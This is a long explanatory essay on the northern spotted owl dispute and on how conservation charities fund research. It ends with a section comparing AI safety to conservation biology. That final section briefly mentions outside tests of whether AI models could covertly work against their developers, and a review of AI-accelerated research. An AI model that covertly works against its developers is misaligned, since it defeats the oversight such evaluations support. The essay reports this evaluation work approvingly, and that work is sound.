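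Critics reasonably questioned the estimate of first-year survival. Young owls leave home, and a biologist who never sees one again can't tell whether it died or settled outside the study area. Researchers later fitted young owls with radio transmitters, estimated how many had left, and raised their survival figures accordingly. A workshop in December 1993 then analysed data from 11 study areas and estimated $\lambda$, the annual rate of population change, at 0.955, with a standard error of 0.017. That is about 2.6 standard errors below 1, the value for a stable population, so the result was unlikely to be due to chance alone. The biologist Jonathan Bart argued that other biases still made the decline look too steep. Noon and McKelvey took the criticism seriously but thought that the weight of evidence still pointed to a decline. They also warned against using the figure to predict future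 numbers, since birth and death rates vary from year to year.

Lande also modelled what happens when young owls have to search for a home in a partly logged landscape. If $h$ is the share of the region that is suitable forest, owls will occupy a share

$$p = 1 - \frac{1-k}{h}$$

of the suitable territories, where $k$ measures how well the owls reproduce and find vacant territories. He estimated $k$ at about 0.79. With suitable forest on 38% of the land, owls fill about 45% of the territories. At 25% they fill 16%, and at 21% they die out, although a fifth of the land is still good habitat.

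This result was alarming for a region still being logged, but nobody knew where the real threshold was. The Thomas committee admitted in 1990 that it couldn't predict the threshold, and Noon and McKelvey wrote six years later that no one had learned more since.

### The Thomas committee

In October 1989 four federal agencies asked Thomas, then a Forest Service biologist, to lead a committee of six in designing a "scientifically credible" plan for the owl. Congress endorsed the assignment in a budget law that also kept some timber sales going in the meantime.

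The committee began with three null hypotheses, statements that researchers assume to be true unless the evidence goes against them: owl numbers were stable or growing, owls had no preference for old forest, and their habitat was not shrinking. The committee rejected all three. If the data had not contradicted them, it would have had no case for a new plan.

The committee's standard put the burden of proof on people who wanted to protect the owl, the reverse of the Society for Conservation Biology's later draft code of ethics. The standard was demanding for a crisis discipline, but it was useful in court because opponents couldn't complain that the committee had assumed its conclusion.

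In *A Conservation Strategy for the Northern Spotted Owl* (1990), Thomas, Forsman and colleagues rejected the government's existing system of small patches meant for one to three pairs each, because a patch could stay empty for years if its only female died. They proposed reserves for at least 20 pairs wherever possible, no more than 12 miles apart. About two-thirds of radio-tracked young owls had travelled at least that far. Loggers could work between the reserves if half of the forest there kept trees averaging 11 inches across and a canopy covering 40% of the sky.

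The committee also treated its map as a set of hypotheses, a method that Murphy and Noon (1992) describe in *Integrating scientific methods with habitat conservation planning*. Each draft rested on testable claims, such as that a reserve was large enough or close enough to its neighbours. When a claim failed, the committee redrew the map, which went through at least ten versions.

Some assumptions in the computer models could not be tested directly, including that females would always find mates and that 60% of each reserve would eventually be good habitat. The models also used round reserves, which have the least edge for their area. Later models with more realistic shapes suggested that a reserve needed 30 to 40 pairs. Noon and McKelvey concluded that the committee's reasoning had been right but that its reserves were the bare minimum. Barry Noon had served on the committee, so he had some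 reason to defend its work, but he also reported that it had been too optimistic.

Thomas and colleagues stated their values more openly than many of the papers that Lackey criticized. They wrote that the best plan for the owl would be to keep all the old forest and grow more. They chose a less protective plan because they wanted some logging of old trees to continue. In the worst case, they expected the owl population to fall by 50% to 60% before it stabilized. They aimed for a "high probability" that owls would still be widespread in a century but did not quantify it, so readers could not tell how much risk to the owl the team was accepting.

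Environmental groups called the plan reckless, while the timber industry called it far too cautious. Criticism from both sides made it harder to dismiss the committee as serving either one, though it didn't show that the plan was right.

### Judge Dwyer and the God Squad

The government neither adopted nor rejected the plan. The Forest Service announced that it would act "in a manner not inconsistent with" it. On May 23, 1991, Judge William Dwyer of the federal court in Seattle ruled that this was not enough and barred the agency from selling timber in owl habitat until it had a lawful plan. He blamed senior officials, not the agencies' scientists, for refusing to follow the law.

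Kareiva, who later argued for working with industry, was a lead witness for the environmental groups in this litigation, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Loggers sat at the back of the courtroom with their children, raising the question of how many jobs an owl is worth. Ecologists can estimate what logging will do to owls, but they cannot answer that question. Congress had already partly answered it by passing laws that required agencies to protect wildlife. Dwyer also found that mills had been losing jobs for years for other reasons, such as modernization and competition from elsewhere.

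The Bureau of Land Management, which controls other federal forests in Oregon, instead sought an exemption from the Endangered Species Act after the Fish and Wildlife Service found that 44 of its timber sales would jeopardize the owl. The request went to the committee that can grant such exemptions, known as the God Squad. Ninety-seven witnesses testified at a month of hearings in Portland in January 1992, where lawyers for the Bureau, the timber industry and Oregon counties attacked the Thomas committee's science. By then, biologists had reported that five owl populations were shrinking by 7.5% a year. According to Marcot and Thomas, environmental groups and the industry each argued the opposite of what they had argued in an earlier court case.

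On May 14 the God Squad voted five to two, the narrowest majority the law allows, to exempt 13 of the 44 sales. It also told the Bureau to follow the government's draft recovery plan, which was close to the Thomas plan that the Bureau had been resisting. The Bureau later withdrew the 13 sales.

Meanwhile the Forest Service had formally adopted the Thomas plan, the best-known scientific plan for the owl, and environmental groups sued again. New data suggested that the death rate of adult females, the most important factor in Lande's formula, was rising. Dwyer ruled in May 1992 that the agency had not dealt properly with new evidence, and he also required it to consider the other species of the old forest.

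Congress could have ended the dispute by changing the law. By June 1992 its members had introduced or were discussing at least nine bills, but none reached a vote of the full House.

### From ten options to the Northwest Forest Plan

President Clinton held a conference on the forests in Portland in April 1993 and gave a team of specialists 60 days to write a plan. They took 90, and more than 600 people contributed. The team presented ten options and left the choice to the administration, as Pielke's honest broker would.

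Clinton chose Option 9, which added more than 800,000 hectares to the reserves in the Thomas plan and protected strips of forest along streams. A slightly amended version became the Northwest Forest Plan on April 13, 1994. The plan covered 24.5 million acres of federal land and put 77% of it in various kinds of reserves.

Biologists disagreed in public about whether this was enough. Fourteen scientists wrote to the government in September 1993, asking it to delay the plan until someone had reviewed all the data on owl survival. The team answered that the current decline could not show whether a plan would work, since its full effect on the forest would take about a century. This is reasonable, because owls will decline while their habitat shrinks, even if the plan eventually stops the loss. But it also meant that early results could not easily count against the plan.

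Environmental groups and the timber industry both challenged the plan, and Dwyer upheld it on December 21, 1994. He accepted the government's standard of at least an 80% likelihood of enough habitat for viable populations. Choosing that figure was the kind of value judgement Wilhere later wrote about, and in this case officials made it openly and Dwyer checked that the law allowed it.

### The timber industry's science

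Timber companies wrote their own alternative plan for federal land, which the Forest Service included in its analysis in 1991. The plan scored poorly on the owl's survival, and outside reviewers, including Stuart Pimm, found that it protected the owl less than the Thomas plan did.

Timber company biologists found many owls on company land in forests only 40 to 70 years old, especially in northwestern California, and in 1993 a trade group asked the government to take California's owls off the list. If owls did well in young forest everywhere, the case for the reserves would fail.

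The Thomas committee had visited these forests in 1990 and offered a plausible explanation. Coastal redwoods grow fast and sprout from their stumps, and the young forest is full of woodrats, which the owls eat. Redwood forest makes up less than 7% of the owl's range, and even there the owls nest where some large old trees remain. One analysis, however, found no link between the amount of old forest in a study area and how well its owls survived and bred. Noon and McKelvey attributed this to scale, since other researchers had found the expected link when they compared the territories of individual pairs.

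The organizers of the 1993 workshop invited every group with at least three years of results, which gave the industry a chance to add its data to everyone else's. Gutiérrez and colleagues report that one industry group took part but withdrew its results before the end, and that two others did not submit theirs. They don't give the groups' reasons, but the companies could no longer say that the joint analysis had ignored their owls.

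The industry did better when it attacked the computer models. A critic could make the proposed reserves look either too small or larger than necessary by changing a few assumptions. Gutiérrez and colleagues wrote that models and survival data had become "weapons of choice" for both sides, and that the public confused the models with the data. Models simulate owls under certain assumptions, while survival rates come from repeated sightings of real owls. Noon and McKelvey argued that the plan never depended much on the models. Owls need large territories of old forest and a population of more than a few pairs, so any workable plan needed large reserves.

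### Timber and jobs

The government expected the Northwest Forest Plan to yield about one billion board feet of timber a year, 73% less than the 1980s average. Between 1990 and 1992, economists had made at least 13 forecasts of how many jobs protecting the owl would eliminate, ranging from several thousand to many tens of thousands.

The economists Ferris and Frank later estimated that timber employment in the affected counties fell by about 16,000 jobs relative to other counties in the region, and by about 32,000 relative to the country as a whole. The first figure may be too low if mills in neighbouring counties also ran short of logs, and the second may be too high if other problems also reduced timber jobs in the region. Canada's timber industry did not decline in the same way, which makes a wider slump a less likely cause. Federal forecasts of 13,000 jobs lost in the short term and 28,000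 in the long term were close to these estimates, while the industry had predicted losses of up to 130,000.

A report by the consulting company ECONorthwest put the job losses lower, at about 9,300, according to the environmental magazine Grist. The report also concluded that protected forests had helped the regional economy by making the Northwest a more attractive place to live. Eichman, Hunt and colleagues (2010) tested that idea and found that the plan did attract people, but that their arrival offset only a little of the lost employment. Most of the lost jobs were in metropolitan counties, but rural counties lost a larger share of theirs, and Portland's growing economy did little to help sawmill workers in small towns.

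Thousands of families lost their income, although the worst forecasts were wrong. Biologists had not denied that this would happen. Thomas and colleagues called the economic assessment critically important but left it to other specialists, as their instructions required.

### Owls since the plan

By the mid-1990s surveyors knew of or suspected about 6,100 pairs of owls, according to *Northern Spotted Owl*, a US government summary. The Thomas committee had counted about 2,000. The count rose because more people were looking in more places, while the banded birds were surviving less well.

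In 1996 Noon and McKelvey thought the owl's prospects over more than a century were "very favorable" if the agencies carried out the plan in full. But Alan Franklin and colleagues reported in 2021 that numbers had fallen by 2% to 9% a year across 11 study areas since the 1990s. In seven of these areas, at most 35% of the 1995 population remained.

The main cause of the spotted owl's continued decline was the barred owl, a larger relative from eastern North America that spread into the region during the 20th century. The barred owl eats a wider range of prey, needs less space and drives spotted owls off their territories. In 1997, Marcot and Thomas mentioned it only in a list of unanswered questions.

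To test how much barred owls mattered, biologists shot them in some places and left them alone in others. In the largest of these experiments, published in 2021, David Wiens of the US Geological Survey and colleagues removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas. Spotted owls then declined by 0.2% a year where barred owls had been removed and by 12.1% a year where they had not. At those rates, 100 pairs would become 98 after ten years with removal and 28 without it.

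This is much stronger evidence than anyone had in the 1990s, because the researchers changed one factor and kept similar areas for comparison. It shows that protecting the forest was not enough, though not that the reserves were pointless. Spotted owls still need old forest, and with less of it they would have had even less room to avoid barred owls.

The result led to the 2024 federal strategy, which allows the killing of up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. Animal welfare groups sued to stop it. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution by Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have cancelled it. Timber groups were among those who defended the strategy, because federal approval for some logging in western Oregon assumes that the shooting will go ahead.

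The forest plan is also under revision. The Forest Service (2024) published a draft amendment that November and received more than 3,400 comments. After the change of administration, environmental groups feared that a new version would allow more logging of old forest (Jefferson Public Radio, 2025). In March 2026 the agency announced that it would analyse further alternatives, with goals including forest restoration and reducing fuel for fires, and that it expected to invite comments that summer (Bagett, 2026). Lawsuits over individual projects continue. On August 31 conservation groups sued over a logging project in Washington's Methow Valley, which they say would allow clearcutting in protected old forest and threaten the owl's critical habitat (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026).

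### The dispute over fire

Whether thinning a forest helps owls depends partly on how severe fire affects them. Removing some trees to prevent severe fires could protect owls if such fires drive them out, but it may do more harm than the fires would if owls can live with them.

Gavin Jones, Zachariah Peery and colleagues studied California spotted owls, a closely related subspecies, after the King Fire of 2014. They reported in 2016 that owls had left most of the badly burned territories and avoided large burned patches when hunting. Chad Hanson, Monica Bond and Derek Lee disagreed, arguing in 2018 and again in 2021 that the harm came mainly from the logging of dead trees after the fire. The effects of fire and logging are hard to separate because loggers tend to go where the fire killed the most trees. Jones and colleagues reported in 2021 that owls had still not returned to severely burned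 territories six years after the fire.

This was the background to the 2019 paper on agenda-driven science by Peery and colleagues. They called advocacy essential for conservation but feared that a bitter conflict would tempt some scientists to misuse research to "win". Peery's co-authors included Gutiérrez and Franklin, whose work on banded owls had helped to restrict logging in the 1990s, so it would be odd to describe them simply as allies of the timber industry.

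Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Hanson's organization, the John Muir Project, campaigns against logging on federal land. The Forest Service, which sells timber and thins forests, has paid for much of the research by Peery's group. Neither fact shows whose analysis is right. Monitoring burned territories that nobody has logged is a better way to find out than making accusations about motives.

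### Why the evidence held up

Forest Service rules already required the agency to maintain viable populations of native vertebrates, so biologists in court did not have to argue that the owl should survive. They only had to say what maintaining a viable population would take. Their testimony was close to the conditional statements that Lackey and Chan were willing to accept from scientists.

The biologists had also made it easy for critics to check their data and reasoning. The Thomas committee let outsiders follow nearly all of its deliberations, and its team included advisers from both the timber industry and environmental groups. The committee sent a draft to reviewers chosen by the presidents of five professional societies, including the Society for Conservation Biology and the Society of American Foresters.

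The government's alternatives were much weaker. In 1990 it announced that the Bureau of Land Management would follow a "Jamison strategy", which was supposed to protect owls equally well with fewer limits on logging. Officials never published the details or explained how it could do so. In 1992 the Interior Secretary proposed another plan, which would have protected only half of the owl's old forest. Government scientists gave the owl a 50% chance of extinction under that plan.

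The biologists also benefited from the way judges review agencies. Zilly and Dwyer asked whether officials had considered the evidence and given reasons, and did not have to decide which scientists were right. Officials failed that test in 1988, 1991 and 1992. They met it in 1994, when the same rule worked against the scientists who wanted more protection. Dwyer added that the plan might not stay lawful if the agencies failed to carry it out or if conditions changed.

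## Large conservation organizations as funders and employers of research

The US government paid for much of the research on the northern spotted owl because the law required it to protect the bird. Elsewhere, a biologist who wanted to study an endangered animal often had to ask a charity for money. In 1985 Soulé named four supporters of field work in conservation biology: the government-backed National Science Foundation and Smithsonian Institution, along with WWF and the New York Zoological Society (now the Wildlife Conservation Society). He wrote that the zoological society was gathering basic information on many of the most endangered large animals. Such funding influenced the field even if nobody distorted a result, because it was available for work on large animals but not for work on beetles.

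The biggest charities then grew quickly. Chapin (2004), in *A Challenge to Conservationists*, reports that the US branch of WWF had 25 employees in the late 1970s, and that the US and international branches together had almost 4,000 by 2004. The Nature Conservancy, which a small group of scientists started in the 1940s, had more than $3 billion in assets. Conservation International began in 1986, when nearly all of the Conservancy's international staff walked out to form their own group. The three organizations' combined yearly revenue doubled from $635 million in 1998 to $1.28 billion in 2002, though this money paid for more than research.

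Some of these organizations also publish research. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) lists 21 authors, of whom 14 work for WWF and four for the Zoological Society of London, another conservation charity.

Donors can also influence a field by funding training. The Society for Conservation Biology says the young scientists on David Smith's fellowship will shape the growth of applied conservation biology. If so, Smith helped determine what kind of scientist the field would have, though not necessarily what those scientists would find.

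### Biodiversity hotspots

In 1979, Norman Myers guessed that the world might soon lose 40,000 species a year. In 1988, he proposed that conservationists concentrate on a few "hotspots" to save as many species as possible per dollar. In *Biodiversity hotspots for conservation priorities*, Myers, Mittermeier and colleagues (2000) defined a hotspot as a region that had at least 1,500 endemic plant species, or 0.5% of the world's total, and had lost at least 70% of its original vegetation.

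Twenty-five regions met the criteria. Their surviving vegetation covered 1.4% of the Earth's land and contained the only remaining habitat of 44% of plant species and 35% of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. The analysis excluded fish, because the data were poor, and also insects and other invertebrates, which probably make up at least 95% of all species.

The Eastern Arc forests of Tanzania and Kenya just qualified as a hotspot, with 1,500 endemic plants, while Queensland's wet tropical forests fell short with about 1,200. The island of New Guinea has around 15,000 endemic plants but did not qualify because most of its forest was still standing. The Indonesian parks on New Guinea that Soulé used as his main example of acting before all the facts are known would therefore have been outside the hotspots. Myers and colleagues also suggested protecting places like New Guinea, as a supplementary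 strategy.

The hotspots attracted a lot of money. The MacArthur Foundation spent $15 million a year on them from 1990, according to Scientific American, and Conservation International later made them its main strategy. By 2000 foundations and charities had invested about $400 million. Myers and colleagues asked for $500 million a year, or roughly $3,500 for each endemic plant and vertebrate species. Total investment reached $750 million by 2003, as Grist reported, and $850 million by 2008, according to a biographical note in Myers (2008). The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave Conservation International $261.2 million for hotspots and tropical wilderness areas. This gift probably accounts for much of the increase after 2000.

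Three of the paper's five authors worked for Conservation International, and its main financial supporter was CEMEX, a Mexican cement company. A cement company seems unlikely to gain from one list of regions over another. Conservation International had an obvious interest in the strategy, but the paper gives the figures for every region, so readers can check how the cutoff affects the list. For example, a cutoff of 90% vegetation loss would leave only 11 of the 25 regions.

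Kareiva and Marvier (2003), in *Conserving Biodiversity Coldspots*, objected that the rule makes sense only if the sole aim is to save the most species in the smallest area. They compared Ecuador, which has about 21,800 species of plants and vertebrates, with Montana, which has 12% as many. If conservationists could protect 20,000 species across the two places, protecting 1,000 more in Ecuador and 1,000 fewer in Montana would raise the protected share from 82% to 87% in Ecuador but reduce it from 74% to 37% in Montana. The total would be the same, but Montana's ecosystems would be much worse off.

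The example is a weaker objection to hotspots than it looks, because it counts all species, while the hotspot rule counts only endemic ones. A plant that disappears from Montana may survive in Wyoming, but a plant endemic to Ecuador that disappears there is extinct. Kareiva and Marvier made a stronger case when they turned to other aims, citing estimates that a hectare of tidal marsh provides nearly $10,000 a year in benefits such as flood control, against about $2,000 for tropical forest. A typical marsh has no endemic plants, so it would rank last on any list of hotspots.

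Kareiva and Marvier thought that donors had been "seduced by the simplicity" of hotspots. Ten percent of the World Bank's biodiversity projects were in Brazil. The three largest conservation charities had a dozen offices in Mexico but only three in Russia and Argentina combined. Russia couldn't qualify for hotspot lists because too little was known about its plants. They wanted donors to reward countries and groups that had already achieved something, wherever they were. Kareiva was not a neutral critic, since The Nature Conservancy, whose chief scientist he became, competed with Conservation International for donors. But he told Scientific American that hotspots had brought a welcome rigour to conservation.

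A letter to *American Scientist* (2003) pointed out that the number and rank of hotspots change as biologists discover more species, and that discoveries depend on how long they spend looking. A donor's choice could therefore reinforce itself, because money for research in a hotspot helps biologists find new species there, which makes the region look even more deserving than one where nobody has looked. Conservation International's *Biodiversity Hotspots* now lists 36 hotspots, covering 2.5% of Earth's land. The increase in their number may reflect both better knowledge of plants and the destruction of more vegetation.

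WWF set its own priorities by dividing the world into ecoregions, large areas that each have a distinct set of species and environmental conditions, and choosing about 200 of them. Because WWF wanted examples of every major kind of habitat, a grassland or a stretch of tundra could make its list despite having few species. Myers and colleagues reported a 92% overlap between their hotspots and the ecoregions that WWF considered most endangered, and took this as support for their choices. But the two groups used much of the same knowledge about plants and forest loss, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would provide.

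Chapin reports that critics, some of them inside the organizations, regarded all these terms, including the Wildlife Conservation Society's "living landscapes", as marketing. Thomas McShane of WWF complained that groups competing for donors made claims "based on little more than theory". The criticism of the marketing is fair, but a slogan can also describe a sensible plan, and researchers could test the hotspot rule against other ways of choosing land.

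### The Living Planet Index

WWF's best-known statistic is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages in partnership with WWF. The index tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, which declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that this figure is not the share of animals lost or of species in decline. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% were falling, 43% were rising and 7% were stable.

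The index is an average of proportional changes. In simplified form, if population $i$ goes from $N_i$ animals to $M_i$, and there are $n$ populations, then

$$I = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_i}{N_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Suppose that one population falls from 100 to 10 and another rises from 100 to 190. There are still 200 animals, but the index is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 1.9} \approx 0.44$, a fall of 56%. (The real calculation goes year by year, because few populations have counts as far back as 1970, and some populations carry more weight than others.)

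Calculating the Living Planet Index this way makes sense because if researchers simply added up animals, a good year for sardines would hide the loss of every rhinoceros. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, published in January 2025, defends the method as an early warning, because a species usually becomes scarcer before it disappears. Ceballos and Ehrlich accused Wiens and Saban of overlooking such declines when counting extinctions.

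The method is also easy to misunderstand. Many readers will take the World Economic Forum's headline, *Animal populations have dropped 69% since 1970*, to mean that 69% of animals are gone. WWF made a similar mistake in its title *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations* (2024), which is wrong if read literally. In the example above, the average size of the two populations is 100 both before and after, yet the index falls by 56%. WWF's 2026 report correctly states that populations declined by an average of 73%, and adds that about half are stable or increasing.

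Critics have found problems with the number itself. A few extreme populations can have a large effect on it. If 95 populations stay the same and five lose 99% of their animals, the index falls by 21%. *Species life‐history strategies affect population responses to temperature and land‐cover changes* cites Brian Leung and colleagues, who found that removing a small fraction of extreme populations greatly changed the global trend. It also cites Falko Buschke and colleagues on how random fluctuations can distort the index even when populations are stable on average. For example, if there are two populations of ten birds, and by chance one drops to five while the other rises to fifteen, the index falls by 13%.

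Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, examined each step of the calculation to find out why the index showed a fall of almost 70% when other studies of the same data had found that increases and decreases roughly balanced. They concluded that several mathematical problems made the index overstate the decline. The argument about early warning doesn't answer this criticism, because an index can give useful warning of a decline and still overstate it.

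The choice of weights matters even more. Biologists have counted far more birds and fish than reptiles, and mostly in rich countries. In McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, the team that runs the index gave more weight to groups and regions with more species. The weighted index fell 58% between 1970 and 2012, compared with 20% for the same data without weights. The weighting is reasonable if the index is supposed to represent the world's vertebrates rather than just the most studied ones, but it also means that a few studies of tropical animals can change the global figure a lot.

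Comparing figures from different editions can't show whether the decline has recently worsened. The reported decline was 69% in the 2022 report and 73% in the 2024 and 2026 reports, but Ritchie notes that each edition recalculates the whole trend from 1970 with new data. The latest edition added many African populations, and the 2022 edition included non-native species that later ones left out. Starting in 1970 also makes some regions look better than they should. The 2024 report put the decline at 95% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 35% in Europe and Central Asia, but Europeans had destroyed much of their wildlife long before 1970.

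### Chapin's charge and the organizations' replies

The anthropologist Mac Chapin had worked with Indigenous peoples for more than 35 years when he published his article in the magazine *World Watch*, accusing WWF, Conservation International and The Nature Conservancy of neglecting the people who lived on the land they wanted to protect. A Conservation International biologist who worked with the Kayapó people of Brazil told him, "I don't care what the Indians want." In the early 1990s the organizations had promised partnerships, but conservationists designed and ran most of the resulting projects, and many failed. Some included plans for crops that nobody knew how to sell. Chapin thought the organizations then gave up on local people and used "science-based" planning as a reason not to consult them.

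Chapin blamed money for much of this. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) gave about $270 million for conservation between 1990 and 2001, and WWF received about 45% of what went to charities. At first WWF let the agency pay for no more than half of any project, but the agency eventually paid for 80% to 90% of some. Chapin argued that organizations with such backers could not easily oppose a government that handed Indigenous land to loggers. Large charities also passed on grants to smaller local ones, which gave them power over what those groups did. The Critical Ecosystem Partnership Fund, which Conservation International set up with the World Bank and others to support local groups in hotspots, gave 78% of its early Latin American grants to Conservation International itself.

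Chapin made a similar argument about companies. The Nature Conservancy had some 1,900 corporate sponsors, which gave it $225 million in 2002. Donors to the three organizations included ExxonMobil, Shell and Monsanto. In 2003 Oxfam America was helping an Amazonian group fight ChevronTexaco, which was also a donor to the big conservation organizations. The case against corporate money is weaker for Conservation International than for some others, because it received about $9 million from companies in 2003, far less than the Moore Foundation's gift. Chapin's examples also concern what the organizations kept quiet about in public, and he gives no case of a company changing a scientific result.

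Flavin reports in *A challenge to conservationists* that Chapin's article brought *World Watch* more letters than anything it had published since 1988. All three organizations replied. Seligmann, in *From Conservation International*, called the article "fraught with errors" and pointed to the group's 1996 policy on Indigenous peoples. He also described its work since 1992 helping the Kayapó replace uncontrolled logging with other income and keep ranchers off their land. McCormick, in *From The Nature Conservancy*, wrote that conservation could not work unless local people were an integral part of it. Roberts, in *From the World Wildlife Fund (WWF)*, objected to Chapin's account of its field work but promised to re-evaluate its policy on Indigenous peoples, review its large programs and listen more closely.

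The replies don't refute the charge, because an organization can have a good policy and ignore it. But Chapin's evidence was also limited. Many of his sources were anonymous, and he admitted that nobody had independently investigated how common the abuses were. He also praised several field offices and singled out the Wildlife Conservation Society's work with the Izoceño Guaraní in Bolivia. In *The author's response*, Chapin welcomed the organizations' agreement that the issues were real and credited WWF with going furthest.

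He was less hopeful in 2022. He told Sridhar, in *A challenge to conservationists*, that the article had started a necessary debate but that the big organizations were trying to co-opt it. He said the environmental staff of large foundations usually came from the big charities and sent money back to their old colleagues.

### Where the money comes from now

In 2025 the Trump administration shut down USAID and cancelled most of its programs. A conservation project that depended on the agency for 80% or 90% of its budget, as some of WWF's once did, would have had little chance of continuing unchanged. The closure showed that a government donor can stop paying for research even if it never interferes with it, which is a different risk from the one Chapin described.

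International funds still support the hotspots. The Critical Ecosystem Partnership Fund reports that by September 2025 it had received $503 million and awarded $333 million in grants since 2000. In June 2026 the Global Environment Facility, which governments finance, approved another $18 million for the fund (Conservation International, *Global Environment Facility Approves $18 Million to Strengthen Civil Society Leadership*, 2026). Conservation International will lead the new work, whose stated purpose is to strengthen local organizations. Down To Earth's *The world has spent 35 years funding biodiversity* reports that biodiversity received $60.3 million of the $144.3 million in the Facility's latest round.

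Private donors can now match or exceed such sums. Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature in 2020. The next year his fund and eight other private funders pledged $5 billion towards protecting 30% of land and sea by 2030. This money will probably fund much research on which places to include in the 30%, but it is less likely to fund studies of whether 30% is the right figure or whether the money would do more good outside protected areas.

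Chapin worried that large, sudden gifts would also harm small Indigenous organizations, because few had enough staff to manage the money. He thought donors should first help those groups with administration, land rights and jobs. Donors who want quick results have an incentive to give to the large charities instead, because these can handle large gifts.

### Whether funding changes findings

The history of hotspots is good evidence that donors influence what biologists study and where they work. It is harder to show that they influence the results. WWF, which raises money from the public, chose to advertise the 58% decline in its weighted Living Planet Index rather than the 20% decline in an unweighted version. But the scientists who run the index published both figures in the same paper and explained the difference.

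Scientists at these organizations also publish views that are inconvenient for conservation charities, as Kareiva did. But he had less protection than a tenured professor, because his critics could complain to his employer, as Soulé, Wilson and others did in 2013. A less senior scientist might have kept quiet.

Money and position may have more influence on whether a study is published than on what it finds. Chapin's article grew out of two studies that the Ford Foundation commissioned in 2003, one on complaints from Indigenous communities and the other on the finances of the three big organizations. The presidents of WWF and the International Union for Conservation of Nature both sat on Ford's board. By Chapin's account, they reviewed the plan for the studies and recommended keeping the results private, and Ford never released them. In 2004 Ford gave both organizations grants to look into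 the problem themselves. Farias replied in *From the Ford Foundation* that Chapin had made factual errors and misrepresented what donors were doing. Even if Chapin's account is accurate in every detail, it shows only that the findings were withheld from readers, not that anyone altered them.

Chapin told Sridhar that a woman who ran a small foundation also tried to stop his own article by offering *World Watch* $30,000 to destroy the 30,000 printed copies and publish a milder version. The magazine refused and sent out the original.

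Chapin also reported that marketing staff at the big organizations "packaged" results from the field, exaggerating successes and playing down doubtful ones. Redford made a similar complaint in *Conservation Biology* eight years later. Both were experienced observers, but neither measured how often results were misrepresented.

In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Conservation scientists could look for a similar effect by collecting many evaluations of one kind of project, such as marine reserves, and comparing those paid for by the organization running the reserve with the rest. They would have to allow for the possibility that charities pay to evaluate their most promising projects, which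 would make the results look better even if every evaluator was honest.

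## What AI safety can and cannot learn from conservation biology

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its researchers measure what these systems can do, try to explain their behaviour, and look for ways to make them safer through training, monitoring and regulation. Many of these researchers work for the companies whose systems they test, so they have a stake in the results, as a conservation charity does when it pays to evaluate its own marine reserve.

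Writers usually compare AI safety with climate change. Dahlgren points out in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both debates centre on a point of no return, and *Notes from the other existential risk* offers AI safety five lessons from the climate movement. Nobody seems to have compared AI safety at any length with conservation biology, or to have called it a crisis discipline in Soulé's sense, so the comparison here is new and untested. It is attractive because conservation biology made many of the same choices about forty years ago, and some of the results are now known.

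### Which harms count as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would include work on biased hiring software and loss of privacy. They write that many researchers would accept this definition but in practice treat such work as marginal and reserve the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophic risks. The boundary affects who gets grants and whom officials consult. Soulé drew a similar boundary when he wrote that new conservation did not deserve to be called conservation.

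Published research on AI safety is broader than the field's public image. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers from before November 2023, only a very small fraction of which dealt explicitly with human extinction. The review would have missed anything researchers posted on their own websites, where much of the argument about catastrophe takes place.

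Soulé published his values as a list, but AI safety has no such list that most of its members would recognize. The field's ordinary terms can hide preferences, as "degraded" does in a paper about a river. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has asked an outside group to test whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The test is worthwhile, but it takes the developer's authority for granted, because a model that faithfully carried out a developer's harmful plan would pass. Researchers who call a model "aligned" should therefore specify whom it is aligned with.

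### Acting on an expectation

In New Guinea, planners drew park boundaries before any biologist had visited the land. The safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also allows action before proof. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make systems more powerful faster than anyone can make them safe. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

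It was hard to tell whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor was above two. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the factor-of-two threshold. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings that week showed that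 Anthropic had already met it.

The act-or-wait calculation for Soulé's parks also applies to AI safety, but the consequences of a mistake fall on different people. A biologist's false alarm about a fish population costs the fishing fleet money. An AI company that raises a false alarm about its own models delays its own products, but if it fails to warn of a real danger, everyone shares the harm. The company therefore has a reason to demand strong evidence of danger, whereas critics of conservation biology suspect its members of demanding too little.

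### Training, publishing and money

The founders of conservation biology wanted university positions and had them within about ten years. AI safety developed mostly outside universities. According to the forum post *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, it came out of two overlapping communities, the rationalists, who discuss online how to reason better, and the effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The post also reports a complaint that the field trains too many researchers compared with other staff.

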